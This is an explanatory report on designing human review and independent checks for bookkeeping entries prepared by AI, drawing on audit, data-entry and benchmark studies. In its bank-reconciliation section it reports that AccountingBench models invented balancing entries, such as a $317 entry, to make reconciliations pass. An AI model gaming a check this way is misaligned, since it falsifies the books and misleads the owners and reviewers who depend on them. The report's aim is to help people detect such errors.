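Layout may also matter. In *The effect of electronic audit environments on performance* (2005), 48 auditors from a Big Four firm looked for seeded errors, and those working on screen found fewer than those working on paper. Screens have improved since then, but with the receipt beside the entry, the reviewer would at least not have to remember one while looking at the other.

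### Coding the entry first, then comparing

In a stricter version, the reviewer uses the documents to choose each entry's account without seeing the AI's choice, and the software shows only the entries where the two choices differ. Data-entry clerks use a similar method called double entry, which is unrelated to double-entry bookkeeping. Someone types the data a second time, and the computer highlights every mismatch.

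In *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking* (2011), Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues planted errors in a spreadsheet of 680 values and asked 38 students to find them. Students who compared the screen with the paper originals by eye left an average of 12.4 errors, while those who typed the data again left 0.5. The researchers don't report how many errors they planted, so the detection rates are unknown.

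*Preventing human error* (Barchard and Pace, 2011) reports a larger experiment with 195 students, in which checking by eye left about 30 times as many errors as double entry (typing the data twice and comparing the two versions). Checking by eye was not significantly better than typing the data once without checking. This suggests that a reviewer who only looks down a list of completed entries may miss many errors.

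Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) tested 412 students in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* and confirmed that double entry was the most accurate method but a slow one. Reading the data aloud by oneself was faster but less accurate. They suggest that people correcting a mismatch should concentrate on the original document rather than on making the two versions agree, and that a new person might do this better. Likewise, a bookkeeper who disagrees with the AI should check the receipt rather than decide which answer looks more plausible.

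All of these students were copying values, so the experiments concern mechanical errors. Clinical research suggests that people make many more errors when they have to interpret what they read. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. The error rate was 0.29% for data typed once and 0.14% for data typed twice, but 6.57% when people had to extract the data from medical records. Choosing an account from a receipt is more like reading a medical record than copying a number. The rates come mostly from different projects, so they don't show exactly how much typing data twice reduces errors.

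A reviewer who codes from the bank feed alone would also disagree with the AI far too often. In Digits' test, people with only that information chose the right account 79.1% of the time. Suppose a reviewer with this accuracy codes 2,000 entries, of which the AI got 60 wrong, and the two make their mistakes independently. The reviewer would disagree with at least 47 of the AI's errors but also with about 405 of its correct entries, so nearly nine in ten disagreements would be the reviewer's mistake. Receipts would make the reviewer much more accurate, but coding every entry by hand would still lose most of the time the AI saves. The method therefore seems better suited to large entries, doubtful ones and random samples.

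### Asking specific questions

With an approve button, reviewers answer only one vague question, whether the entry is all right. The software could instead ask them what the studio bought, which month the cost belongs to, and whether the books already contain the same bill. Each question corresponds to an error that the usual screen hides.

The most relevant experiment concerns default judgments, which a judge can grant to the plaintiff when a defendant never responds to a lawsuit. Court attorneys in Los Angeles spend about four minutes checking each debt-collection case against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built software to help with these checks and tested it with 66 law students.

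The students had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 real cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. They all answered the same specific questions, such as whether the plaintiff had stated the date of the last payment. In half the reviews, they also saw the AI's answer to each question, a short explanation and quotations linked to the relevant pages. The table restates the results as detection rates and false alarm rates.

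| Defect in the case | Detection without AI | Detection with AI | False alarms without AI | False alarms with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should have prevented the judgment | 73% | 82% | 18% | 9% |
| Should have reduced the amount | 61% | 94% | 7% | 9% |
| Needed an amendment first | 86% | 89% | 31% | 18% |

Students with the AI were also 26% faster on the average requirement. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, but accepted some wrong answers on questions that students without the AI had answered correctly. The AI was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, so its mistakes were nearly as rare as a good bookkeeping system's.

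These figures are encouraging for reviewers who have the documents in front of them, but some rest on very few cases. Only 11 reviews in each group involved a defect that should have prevented the judgment. When time ran out, the website marked any unanswered requirement as satisfied, which could account for some of the defects that the slower group missed. The gains were largest where students had to search many pages for a fact. For the chain of ownership of a debt, which took more reasoning, each group caught three of the six defects. Checking a card payment against a one-page receipt takes less searching, so the gain there may be smaller.

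The software's method of quoting would carry over well to bookkeeping. It extracted passages, looked for each one in the original file, and discarded any it couldn't find before writing its recommendation. Bookkeeping software that worked this way could not quote an invoice line that didn't exist, though it could still quote the wrong invoice.

Both groups answered the checklist's specific questions, so the experiment doesn't measure the checklist's effect. Worledge and colleagues think the checklist may have helped. In a random sample of 92 requests for judgment, the court had granted all of them, although six had a defect that should have prevented it. Even the students without AI rejected most cases with such defects. But the students also had more than twice as long per case as the court did.

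Ghosh and colleagues isolated the effect of questions in an experiment with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. Before judging the AI's draft, some people had to identify assumptions behind its plan, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and some did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to the mental effort people reported. Doing both was no better and may have been worse. But people thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so customer ratings would have favored the less effective question.

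In bookkeeping, the software might ask the reviewer what the proposed account assumes about the purchase. Recording the printer under "office supplies" assumes that the shop sold the studio more paper or toner, and the receipt would show otherwise. Bookkeeping is very different from writing tasks, but adding this question would take little effort.

Badly chosen questions can hide the error. In Xu, Dahmani and colleagues' *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an AI divided difficult questions into about nine subtasks each, sent people the subtasks it was unsure of, and combined the answers. Human accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual questions that required a search, but fell by 42 on graduate-level science questions. Each figure is based on a small number of questions, because the final test of the method included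 only 122.

On tasks that involved detecting deception, dividing the work made no difference. The AI asked people about the content of a conversation, such as its gardening advice, but not whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Bookkeeping software could make the same mistake by asking only whether the printer's amount, date and supplier match the bank feed. The reviewer would correctly answer yes to all three questions and approve an entry that was wrong in another way.

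Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers with reasons, much as QuickBooks offers categories to "Consider". Accuracy rose by 17 points on questions the AI had answered correctly. It also rose by 5 points on questions the AI had got wrong, but that could have been chance. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

Questions may also narrow the reviewer's attention too much. In *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*, Bamber and Ramsay told half of the auditors to look for only one kind of error and the other half to look for every kind. The auditors who looked for only one kind were slower and less accurate, although the professional literature advised working this way. A set of questions should therefore cover the whole entry and allow the reviewer to report other problems.

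Answering three questions per entry, at five seconds each, would add more than eight hours of review in a month with 2,000 entries. A business could ask them only about large or doubtful entries, but it would miss errors made with high confidence, such as those in the hosting payments.

### Removing bulk approval

Without bulk approval, the reviewer has to deal with each entry separately. No experiment seems to have measured the effect, but the earlier formula for escaped errors gives an upper limit. Suppose the reviewer approves 1,200 of the 2,000 entries in bulk without reading them, and those entries contain 20 of the 60 errors. A reviewer who detects half of the errors in the entries they read would catch 20 of the other 40. If they also read the 1,200 entries equally well, they would catch 10 more.

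At 15 seconds per entry, that takes five hours, or 30 minutes for each extra error caught. The extra time is worthwhile if a missed error would later waste two hours, but not if it would waste 30 minutes.

The reviewer may also click 1,200 times without checking the entries. The students who checked data by eye could look at each value, but this helped them little. A compromise would be to allow bulk approval only for payments to the same supplier, shown together with their amounts. The printer would then stand out, but the hosting payments would still look normal.

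### Planting errors and reporting the scores

A supervisor can plant errors among the AI's entries, count how many the reviewer flags and report the result. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends doing this periodically and sharing the scores anonymously with the whole team. Coney also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are, because high confidence with low accuracy is a sign of complacency. Coney offers this as advice and does not test whether such programs work.

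A supervisor can plant errors to estimate how many real ones the reviewer misses. Suppose the supervisor plants 20 errors and the reviewer catches 12 of them, along with 30 of the AI's own. A detection rate of 60% implies that the AI made about 50 errors, so the reviewer missed about 20. But with only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which puts the number of missed errors between about 7 and 53. Several months of results would narrow the range.

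Planting errors might also improve detection by making errors less rare. In the earlier signal detection example, a reviewer facing 60 errors in 2,000 entries missed about 22. If the supervisor plants 60 more, the error rate rises from 3% to 5.8%, and the best cutoff falls from 2.66 to 2.43. The reviewer then misses about 17 of the real errors, while false alarms rise from 8 to 15. This assumes that the reviewer adjusts to the higher rate and that the planted errors look like real ones.

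Reporting the scores could also keep reviewers from underestimating the AI's error rate, because it would show them errors they had missed.

The results apply only to the kinds of error the supervisor plants. The supervisor has to remove the planted errors before the close and keep the software from learning from them.

### Adding a reviewer or changing reviewers

Bamber and Ramsay found that the combined reviews of seniors and managers were more effective than those of either rank alone. Each added reviewer takes the same amount of time but finds fewer new errors. If one reviewer finds 30 of 60 errors, a second who works independently and equally well finds 15 of the remaining 30.

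How a reviewer conducts the review may affect the preparer's work. *Electronic versus face-to-face review* (Brazel, Agoglia and Hatfield, 2004) compared auditors who expected to discuss their work with a reviewer in person, auditors who expected an electronic review, and auditors who expected no review. Those expecting a meeting made better judgments and were less influenced by the previous year's workpapers, but they worked less efficiently. Those expecting an electronic review generally did no better than those expecting none.

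These results concern preparers and don't measure how many errors reviewers catch. Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel (2007) therefore matched preparers with reviewers in *The effects of audit review format on the quality of workpaper documentation*. Preparers generally left weaker documentation when the review was electronic. The reviewers didn't recognize or make up for this, and their own judgments suffered.

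A junior bookkeeper who approves an AI's entries might check them more carefully if a senior colleague were going to ask about some of them in person. By analogy with the prior-year workpapers, the junior might also be less inclined to accept the account used for the hosting company last month. Neither experiment tested this arrangement, and meeting would take both people's time.

Coney also recommends rotating reviewers and bringing in outsiders, who lack the familiarity that leads to complacency. Rotation could break a habit such as approving the hosting payment every month. But the new reviewer takes over someone else's rules and past decisions, and an audit experiment suggests that this has its own drawback.

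Li, Brazel and colleagues (2023), in *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, gave 173 Dutch auditors an invented client whose sales were growing while measures such as its number of customers fell sharply, a possible sign of fraud. Most of the auditors worked from charts that showed this mismatch. Some had helped a little to develop the charts, while others had inherited them from a colleague, with or without a memo on how the colleague had made them. The rest had no charts and worked from the data.

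Of those who had helped develop the charts, 54% asked for more testing, compared with 34% of those who inherited them with the memo and 26% of those who inherited them without it. In its press release, NC State (2025) calls the result with the memo "substantially better" than without it, but that difference could easily be chance. The memo had a clearer effect on whether auditors would raise the warning sign with the client or their own manager. With the memo, 47% would, compared with 21% without it.

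Auditors who had no charts did about as well on this measure, at 53%, but spent 42% longer on the data than those who had helped develop the charts. This offers some support for sending reviewers to the source documents, though it takes more time. It also suggests that a bookkeeper taking over a client should get a note explaining the client's accounts and the rules the AI has learned. Auditors spent about two minutes on the page with the memo, so the reading takes little time.

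### Making it as easy to disagree as to agree

A reviewer can suspect an error and still approve it. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the groups differed significantly in how often they acted on the warning sign, but not in how often they noticed it. Every group had heard that the work was about to go over budget and that a deadline was near. A bookkeeper who doubts the printer entry on the last day of the month faces similar pressure, because disagreeing means finding the receipt and choosing another account.

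Software could offer a "query" button beside the approve button that sends the entry to a list without asking the reviewer for the right answer. In the emissions experiment, people who only had to mark a figure as wrong missed fewer errors than people who also had to correct it, but they raised more false alarms. The button would probably help most with conceptual errors, where a reviewer may suspect that an account is wrong without knowing the right one. Someone else would have to resolve the queries before the close. If the button led the reviewer to flag 8% of correct entries instead of 5%, the person resolving the queries would have 58 more entries to look up each month.

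Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) found that practicing auditors were less skeptical when investigating a data tool's red flags if more of those flags were false alarms. Bookkeepers might similarly stop taking queries seriously if nearly all of them concerned correct entries, so a business should track how many queries lead to a correction.

### How the changes compare

The ratings in the table show how strong the evidence is that a change helps people catch errors in general, and they would be lower for bookkeeping. "Borrowed" means the evidence comes from outside accounting.

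| Design change | Errors it should help with | Strength of evidence | Where tested | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt before the AI's answer | Wrong account, asset booked as an expense, wrong period | Mixed for deciding first; little on the order of documents | Borrowed | Reading time; people may find it frustrating |
| Reviewer codes first, then compares | Mechanical errors; perhaps wrong accounts if receipts are available | Strong for copied data, untested for choosing accounts | Borrowed | Much of the time the AI saves; many mismatches |
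| Specific questions | Whatever the questions cover | Moderate | Borrowed | Time per entry; badly chosen questions hide errors |
| Each reviewer looks for one kind of error | None; overall accuracy fell | Moderate evidence of harm | Accounting (audit) | Slower reviews |
| No bulk approval | Errors visible in entries that nobody now reads | None | Untested | About five hours for 1,200 entries |
| Seeded errors with scores | The kinds planted | Weak: advice and theory | Borrowed | Preparation; seeded errors may stay in the books |
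| Second reviewer | Mechanical and conceptual errors | Moderate | Accounting (audit) | A second person's time |
| Face-to-face follow-up | Errors from copying earlier treatment | Moderate for preparers, untested for approvers | Accounting (audit) | Meetings and slower work |
| Rotating reviewers | Errors approved out of habit | Weak; inheriting others' tests reduced follow-up | Advice, with related audit evidence | Handover and learning the client's books |
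| Query button | Suspected errors the reviewer can't correct | Moderate | Borrowed | More false alarms |

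## Checks that do not depend on the rationale

Every change to the review task still relies on a person noticing an error in an entry. Accountants also compare the books with records that the AI did not write, such as bank statements, delivery notes and earlier totals. These comparisons work equally well whether the AI's rationale is good, bad or missing, and some can reveal entries that were left out.

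### Bank reconciliation

To reconcile a bank account, a bookkeeper matches each line of the bank statement with an entry in the ledger and lists whatever remains on either side. Once the ledger includes any bank charges, the two balances should differ only because of timing:

ledger balance = statement balance + deposits the bank has not yet credited − payments it has not yet taken out

Checking the ledger against the bank statement reveals payments that were never recorded, entries for payments that never happened, and amounts that were copied wrongly. It reveals less when the ledger entries come from the bank feed, because the bookkeeper is then comparing two copies of the same data.

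A reconciliation can't reveal an error that leaves the bank account correct. For example, only the second of the two entries for the studio's $640 bill affected the bank account. The first stays on the list of unpaid bills, where a bookkeeper could find it by comparing the list with the supplier's statement.

Matching individual lines finds more errors than comparing balances. The invented $317 entry makes the balances agree, but no line on the bank statement corresponds to it. Since the AccountingBench models used entries like this to pass reconciliations, anyone checking an AI's reconciliation should look at the entries that made the balances agree.

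It also helps to reconcile every account. If the AI records the studio's $5,000 transfer as sales and ignores the withdrawal from savings, the checking account matches its bank statement but the savings account is off by $5,000. If the AI records the withdrawal as an expense, both accounts match and reconciliation misses the error. A search for equal amounts leaving one account and entering another within a few days would find it.

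### Matching invoices with orders and deliveries

A three-way match compares the purchase order (what the business agreed to buy), the record of what arrived, and the supplier's invoice. The checker looks for differences in the supplier, item, quantity and price. If the studio orders ten boxes of paper at $42 each, receives eight and gets an invoice for $420, the match shows that the supplier has charged $84 too much. If the studio pays the invoice anyway, the bank reconciliation will not reveal the overcharge.

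The match can also expose a second invoice for the same order, or a delivery with no invoice, which may mean the books leave out a debt. It doesn't test whether the AI chose the right account, but an order for "one large-format printer" shows the checker what the studio bought. A business could also choose the account when it places the order and later compare it with the AI's choice.

Small businesses rarely write purchase orders for rent, train tickets or subscriptions, so many of their entries have nothing to match.

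### Duplicate searches and cut-off tests

A duplicate search compares each entry with the others, including those from earlier months, by supplier, amount, date and invoice number. A search by invoice number raises few false alarms, but it would miss the $640 pair because the bank line has no invoice number. Searching for the same supplier and amount within 60 days would find the pair, but it would also flag the studio's $310 hosting payment every month. Neither search finds a duplicate if a fee or exchange rate has changed one of the amounts.

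A cut-off test checks whether entries are in the right month. For entries and payments from just before and after the month's end, the bookkeeper compares the recorded dates with the dates of the work or delivery on the documents. For December, this would find both the $1,800 legal bill that the studio recorded in January and the missing $400 electricity bill.

However, the documents have to arrive in time. If the studio closes December on January 5 and the electricity bill comes on January 12, the bookkeeper has to estimate the amount. Closing the books a week sooner, as accountants using AI did in the field study, leaves less time for late bills to arrive.

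### Comparing account totals with expected values

A bookkeeper can also estimate what each account's total should be and investigate large differences. The simplest estimate is last month's total. Suppose the studio buys the $4,300 printer in October and the AI records it as office supplies. The bank reconciliation looks like this:

| | Bank statement | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | $18,200 | $18,200 |
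| Money in | $21,500 | $21,500 |
| Printer | −$4,300 | −$4,300 |
| Other money out | −$13,600 | −$13,600 |
| Closing balance | $21,800 | $21,800 |

The reconciliation shows no discrepancy because it covers only the bank side of the entry, and the error is in the debit. The bookkeeper then compares October's expense accounts with September's and sees that office supplies have risen from $600 to $4,900. If the studio investigates any change of more than $500, the bookkeeper opens the account, finds a single entry for the $4,300 difference and asks for the receipt. Moving the printer to equipment brings office supplies back to $600 and raises October's profit by $4,300, less the month's depreciation (about $72 if the studio spreads the cost over five years).

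The comparison works here because the studio normally spends about the same amount on supplies each month. If the total often varied by several thousand dollars, the printer would not stand out. A $300 printer would stay below the threshold in any month.

Comparing months also misses an error that repeats, such as the hosting payments, but an estimate based on other information can find it. The studio charges its clients for hosting, so hosting income with no hosting cost should prompt a question. For a loan, the bookkeeper can calculate the interest from the balance and the rate. If the studio owes $44,000 at 6% a year, one month's interest is $44,000 × 0.06 / 12 = $220. A zero total in the interest account shows that the AI has not split the repayment.

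### Software that looks for unusual entries

Auditors also search whole ledgers for suspicious entries, traditionally with fixed rules called journal entry tests. *AuditCopilot* (Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2025) compared such rules with language models and with an isolation forest, a statistical method that repeatedly splits the data at random and flags the entries that take the fewest splits to separate from the rest. The table shows results for 5,000 entries from a simulated company, 50 of them anomalous.

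| Method | Anomalies found | False alarms | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 50 | 942 | 5% |
| Isolation forest | 50 | 169 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 50 | 466 | 10% |
| Gemma 7B | 50 | 68 | 42% |
| Mistral 8B | 48 | 12 | 80% |

At two minutes per flag, a person would need 33 hours to check the flags from the fixed rules and two hours to check Mistral's. GPT-5 mini was the newest model in the test, but it raised far more false alarms than the two small models below it in the table.

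Mistral did much worse on 5,000 transactions from a real ledger, where it found 295 of 329 anomalies but raised 468 false alarms. Gemma 7B found 256 with only 32 false alarms, but its instructions included the isolation forest's verdict. Without that verdict, it raised 1,973 false alarms. The best model for one set of books may therefore be a poor choice for another.

The real ledger had no independent record of which entries were wrong, so Kadir and colleagues labeled the anomalies with rule-based tests. The results for that ledger show how closely the models agreed with the rules, and some of the "false alarms" may have been real errors that the rules missed.

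Anomaly searches also flag unusual entries whether or not they are wrong. They might flag the printer because of its price, but they would probably flag it even if it were recorded correctly. The hosting payments are among the most regular entries in the studio's books, so these searches are unlikely to find them.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read both documents and ledger entries, so it could in principle run any of these checks. Results on the contradictions that Tumpati and colleagues planted in the FinBalance documents show which comparisons models handle well. Each percentage combines 60 attempts by six models.

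| Planted contradiction | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Closing bank balance doesn't fit the listed transactions | 98% |
| Two banks show different amounts for one transfer | 97% |
| Two incompatible transactions share a reference | 68% |
| Invoice total doesn't add up | 60% |
| Documents don't support a claim to recover tax | 23% |

Across all 23 kinds of contradiction, the models noticed a problem in 80% of attempts and named the right one in 72%. Newer models would probably do better, but a spreadsheet formula can add up an invoice correctly every time. It makes sense to leave such arithmetic to ordinary software and use language models for comparisons that require reading.

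*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 973 financial documents with 4,123 planted errors. The documents are mostly Chinese research reports, contracts and other long texts. The benchmark came out in August 2026, but its results by error type cover only older models. GPT-4o had the best overall score, and the table gives its results for five of the 15 error types.

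| Planted error | Share found | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 90% | 74% |
| Contradictory dates | 80% | 39% |
| Misused financial term | 67% | 60% |
| Figures that should agree but don't | 60% | 9% |
| Wrong calculation | 22% | 6% |

GPT-4o did worst on the two numerical errors, which are the most relevant to bookkeeping. It may have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to write the errors, which experts then checked.

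The newest model tested, GPT-5, reviewed only a set of 56 English documents. It found half of the 198 errors, and 57% of its flags were right. On a sample of the main documents, two second-year finance students found between 44% and 61% of the errors in each broad category, and about 84% of their flags were right. The students found no more errors than GPT-4o, but they raised far fewer false flags. He and colleagues left out balance sheets and income statements because checking those often requires extensive historical data.

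*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tests whether models can tell if the numbers in financial statements are consistent. Panda took the statements of 43 large US companies and made altered copies, each with one figure changed, usually by 0.5% to 20%. The main test used the 43 originals and 62 altered copies.

The newest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged all 62 altered statements but also all 43 originals, so their verdicts did not show which statements were wrong. Nine of the 14 models flagged at least 95% of the originals. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, did best, flagging every altered statement and none of the originals. But some of the altered figures were easy to spot because they had decimals in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded them, Sonnet 4's detection rate fell to 79%.

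Most of the false alarms Panda examined came from missing information rather than bad arithmetic. Cisco's simplified balance sheet gave total current assets of $35.0 billion but listed only $18.2 billion of them, made up of cash, inventory and money owed by customers. GPT-4.1 reported the difference as an error. The instructions may have encouraged this by listing simple sums for the models to check, so the newest models might do much better with different instructions.

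Earlier research suggests that fuller records may help catch errors. In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 invented transactions along with each financial statement. The model correctly judged whether each statement contained errors. When a statement had one error, it identified the wrong row 74% of the time, but it completed the whole audit, including a corrected statement, only 4% of the time.

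Panda also tried a program with 15 fixed rules. On the full set of altered statements, the program found 53% of the errors and raised no false alarms. It caught every mismatch between two statements, such as different net income figures, but only 14% of the errors in comparisons between years. With 30 rules, it caught every error but also flagged every original statement. A business that adds rules to catch more errors should therefore also test them on books it knows to be right.

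### When a second model makes the same mistake

A business might have a second AI choose an account for every entry and send a person the entries where the two AIs disagree. An error then escapes only if both make the same wrong choice. If the first AI makes 60 errors,

escaped errors = 60 × s × a

where s is the share of those 60 entries that the second AI also gets wrong, and a is the share of these joint failures in which both choose the same wrong account.

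If the second AI is wrong on a random 3% of entries, s is 0.03 and fewer than two errors go undetected. But the same entries are likely to be hard for both AIs, for instance because neither has the receipt. If s is 0.6 and a is 0.87, 31 errors go undetected, about as many as a human reviewer who detects half would miss.

The 0.6 is invented, but the 0.87 comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice test of legal knowledge. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, lower than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Two AIs choosing from dozens of accounts would agree by chance less often than on a multiple-choice test, so the overlap in bookkeeping could be smaller.

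*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. Counting all agreement would exaggerate the overlap in their errors, because accurate models often agree by both being right. When both were wrong, two models agreed substantially more often if they were more accurate, or if they had the same developer or underlying design. A second model from another company should therefore be a better check, though two leading models may still share many errors.

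Evidence from accounting shows that models share a weakness, but it doesn't measure how often they choose the same wrong account. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) tested whether 12 recent models could reproduce the entries that seven organizations had recorded for 118 cryptocurrency transactions. In each model's best of three attempts, the amounts were right 97.8% of the time on average, but the most important account only 56.3%. Models from every developer showed this pattern. The researchers work for a company in this field. Their answer key was whatever each organization had recorded, so some of the "errors" may be differences in accounting policy.

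Benchek and colleagues found that models sometimes made the same mistakes in the APEX-Accounting tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, both reported the floor area of one new lease as the total for the whole company. But the two highest-scoring models differed in which tasks they solved. In eight attempts per task, Claude Fable 5 fully solved 16 tasks that Muse Spark 1.1 never did, and Muse Spark fully solved 18 that Claude never did. A second model can therefore get some tasks right that the first gets wrong, but a person still has to work out which answer is right.

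No published experiment appears to have tested whether a second model finds more of the first model's errors when it can't see the first model's rationale. Hiding the rationale should prevent the second model from following a persuasive but wrong argument, and auditors likewise found more errors when they worked separately. The business would also need to hide the account the first model proposed, since that answer alone could influence the second model.

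But hiding the rationale doesn't help with missing information. Giving the second model the receipt for the printer would probably help more than switching to another company's model.

### Which check suits which error

The pairings in the table follow from what each check compares. No study has measured how often these checks catch each kind of error in AI-prepared books.

| Error | Check most likely to catch it | When the check fails |
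|---|---|---|
| Amount copied wrongly | Bank reconciliation | The business also paid the wrong amount |
| Wrong account, once | Comparison with last month's total | The amount is small or the account varies a lot |
| Wrong account, every month | Comparison with a related figure, such as hosting income | The cost has no related figure |
| Asset booked as an expense | Comparison with last month's total | The asset is cheap or spending is uneven |
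| Wrong period | Cut-off test | The invoice doesn't give the date of the work |
| Duplicate | Duplicate search or supplier's statement | The two amounts differ and the supplier sends no statement |
| Transfer booked as income | Search for equal amounts in the business's own accounts | The other account is not in the books |
| Loan repayment not split | Interest calculation or lender's statement | The bookkeeper doesn't have the loan's terms |
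| Omission | Cut-off test or three-way match | No outside record exists |
| Invented balancing entry | Bank reconciliation, line by line | The checker compares only the balances |

Small purchases recorded in the wrong account are likely to get past both the approval step and these checks. A $90 train ticket recorded as office supplies still matches the bank statement and barely changes the month's total. One such error hardly matters, but a faulty rule can produce hundreds of them.

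Errors in recording a purchase are also hard to catch when the receipt doesn't show what the purchase was for. If the studio's owner buys a laptop for a child with the company card, the receipt, the bank line and the equipment account can all look right, and only someone who knows who uses the laptop can correct the entry. An unrecorded cash sale is even harder to catch because it often leaves no document to compare with the books.
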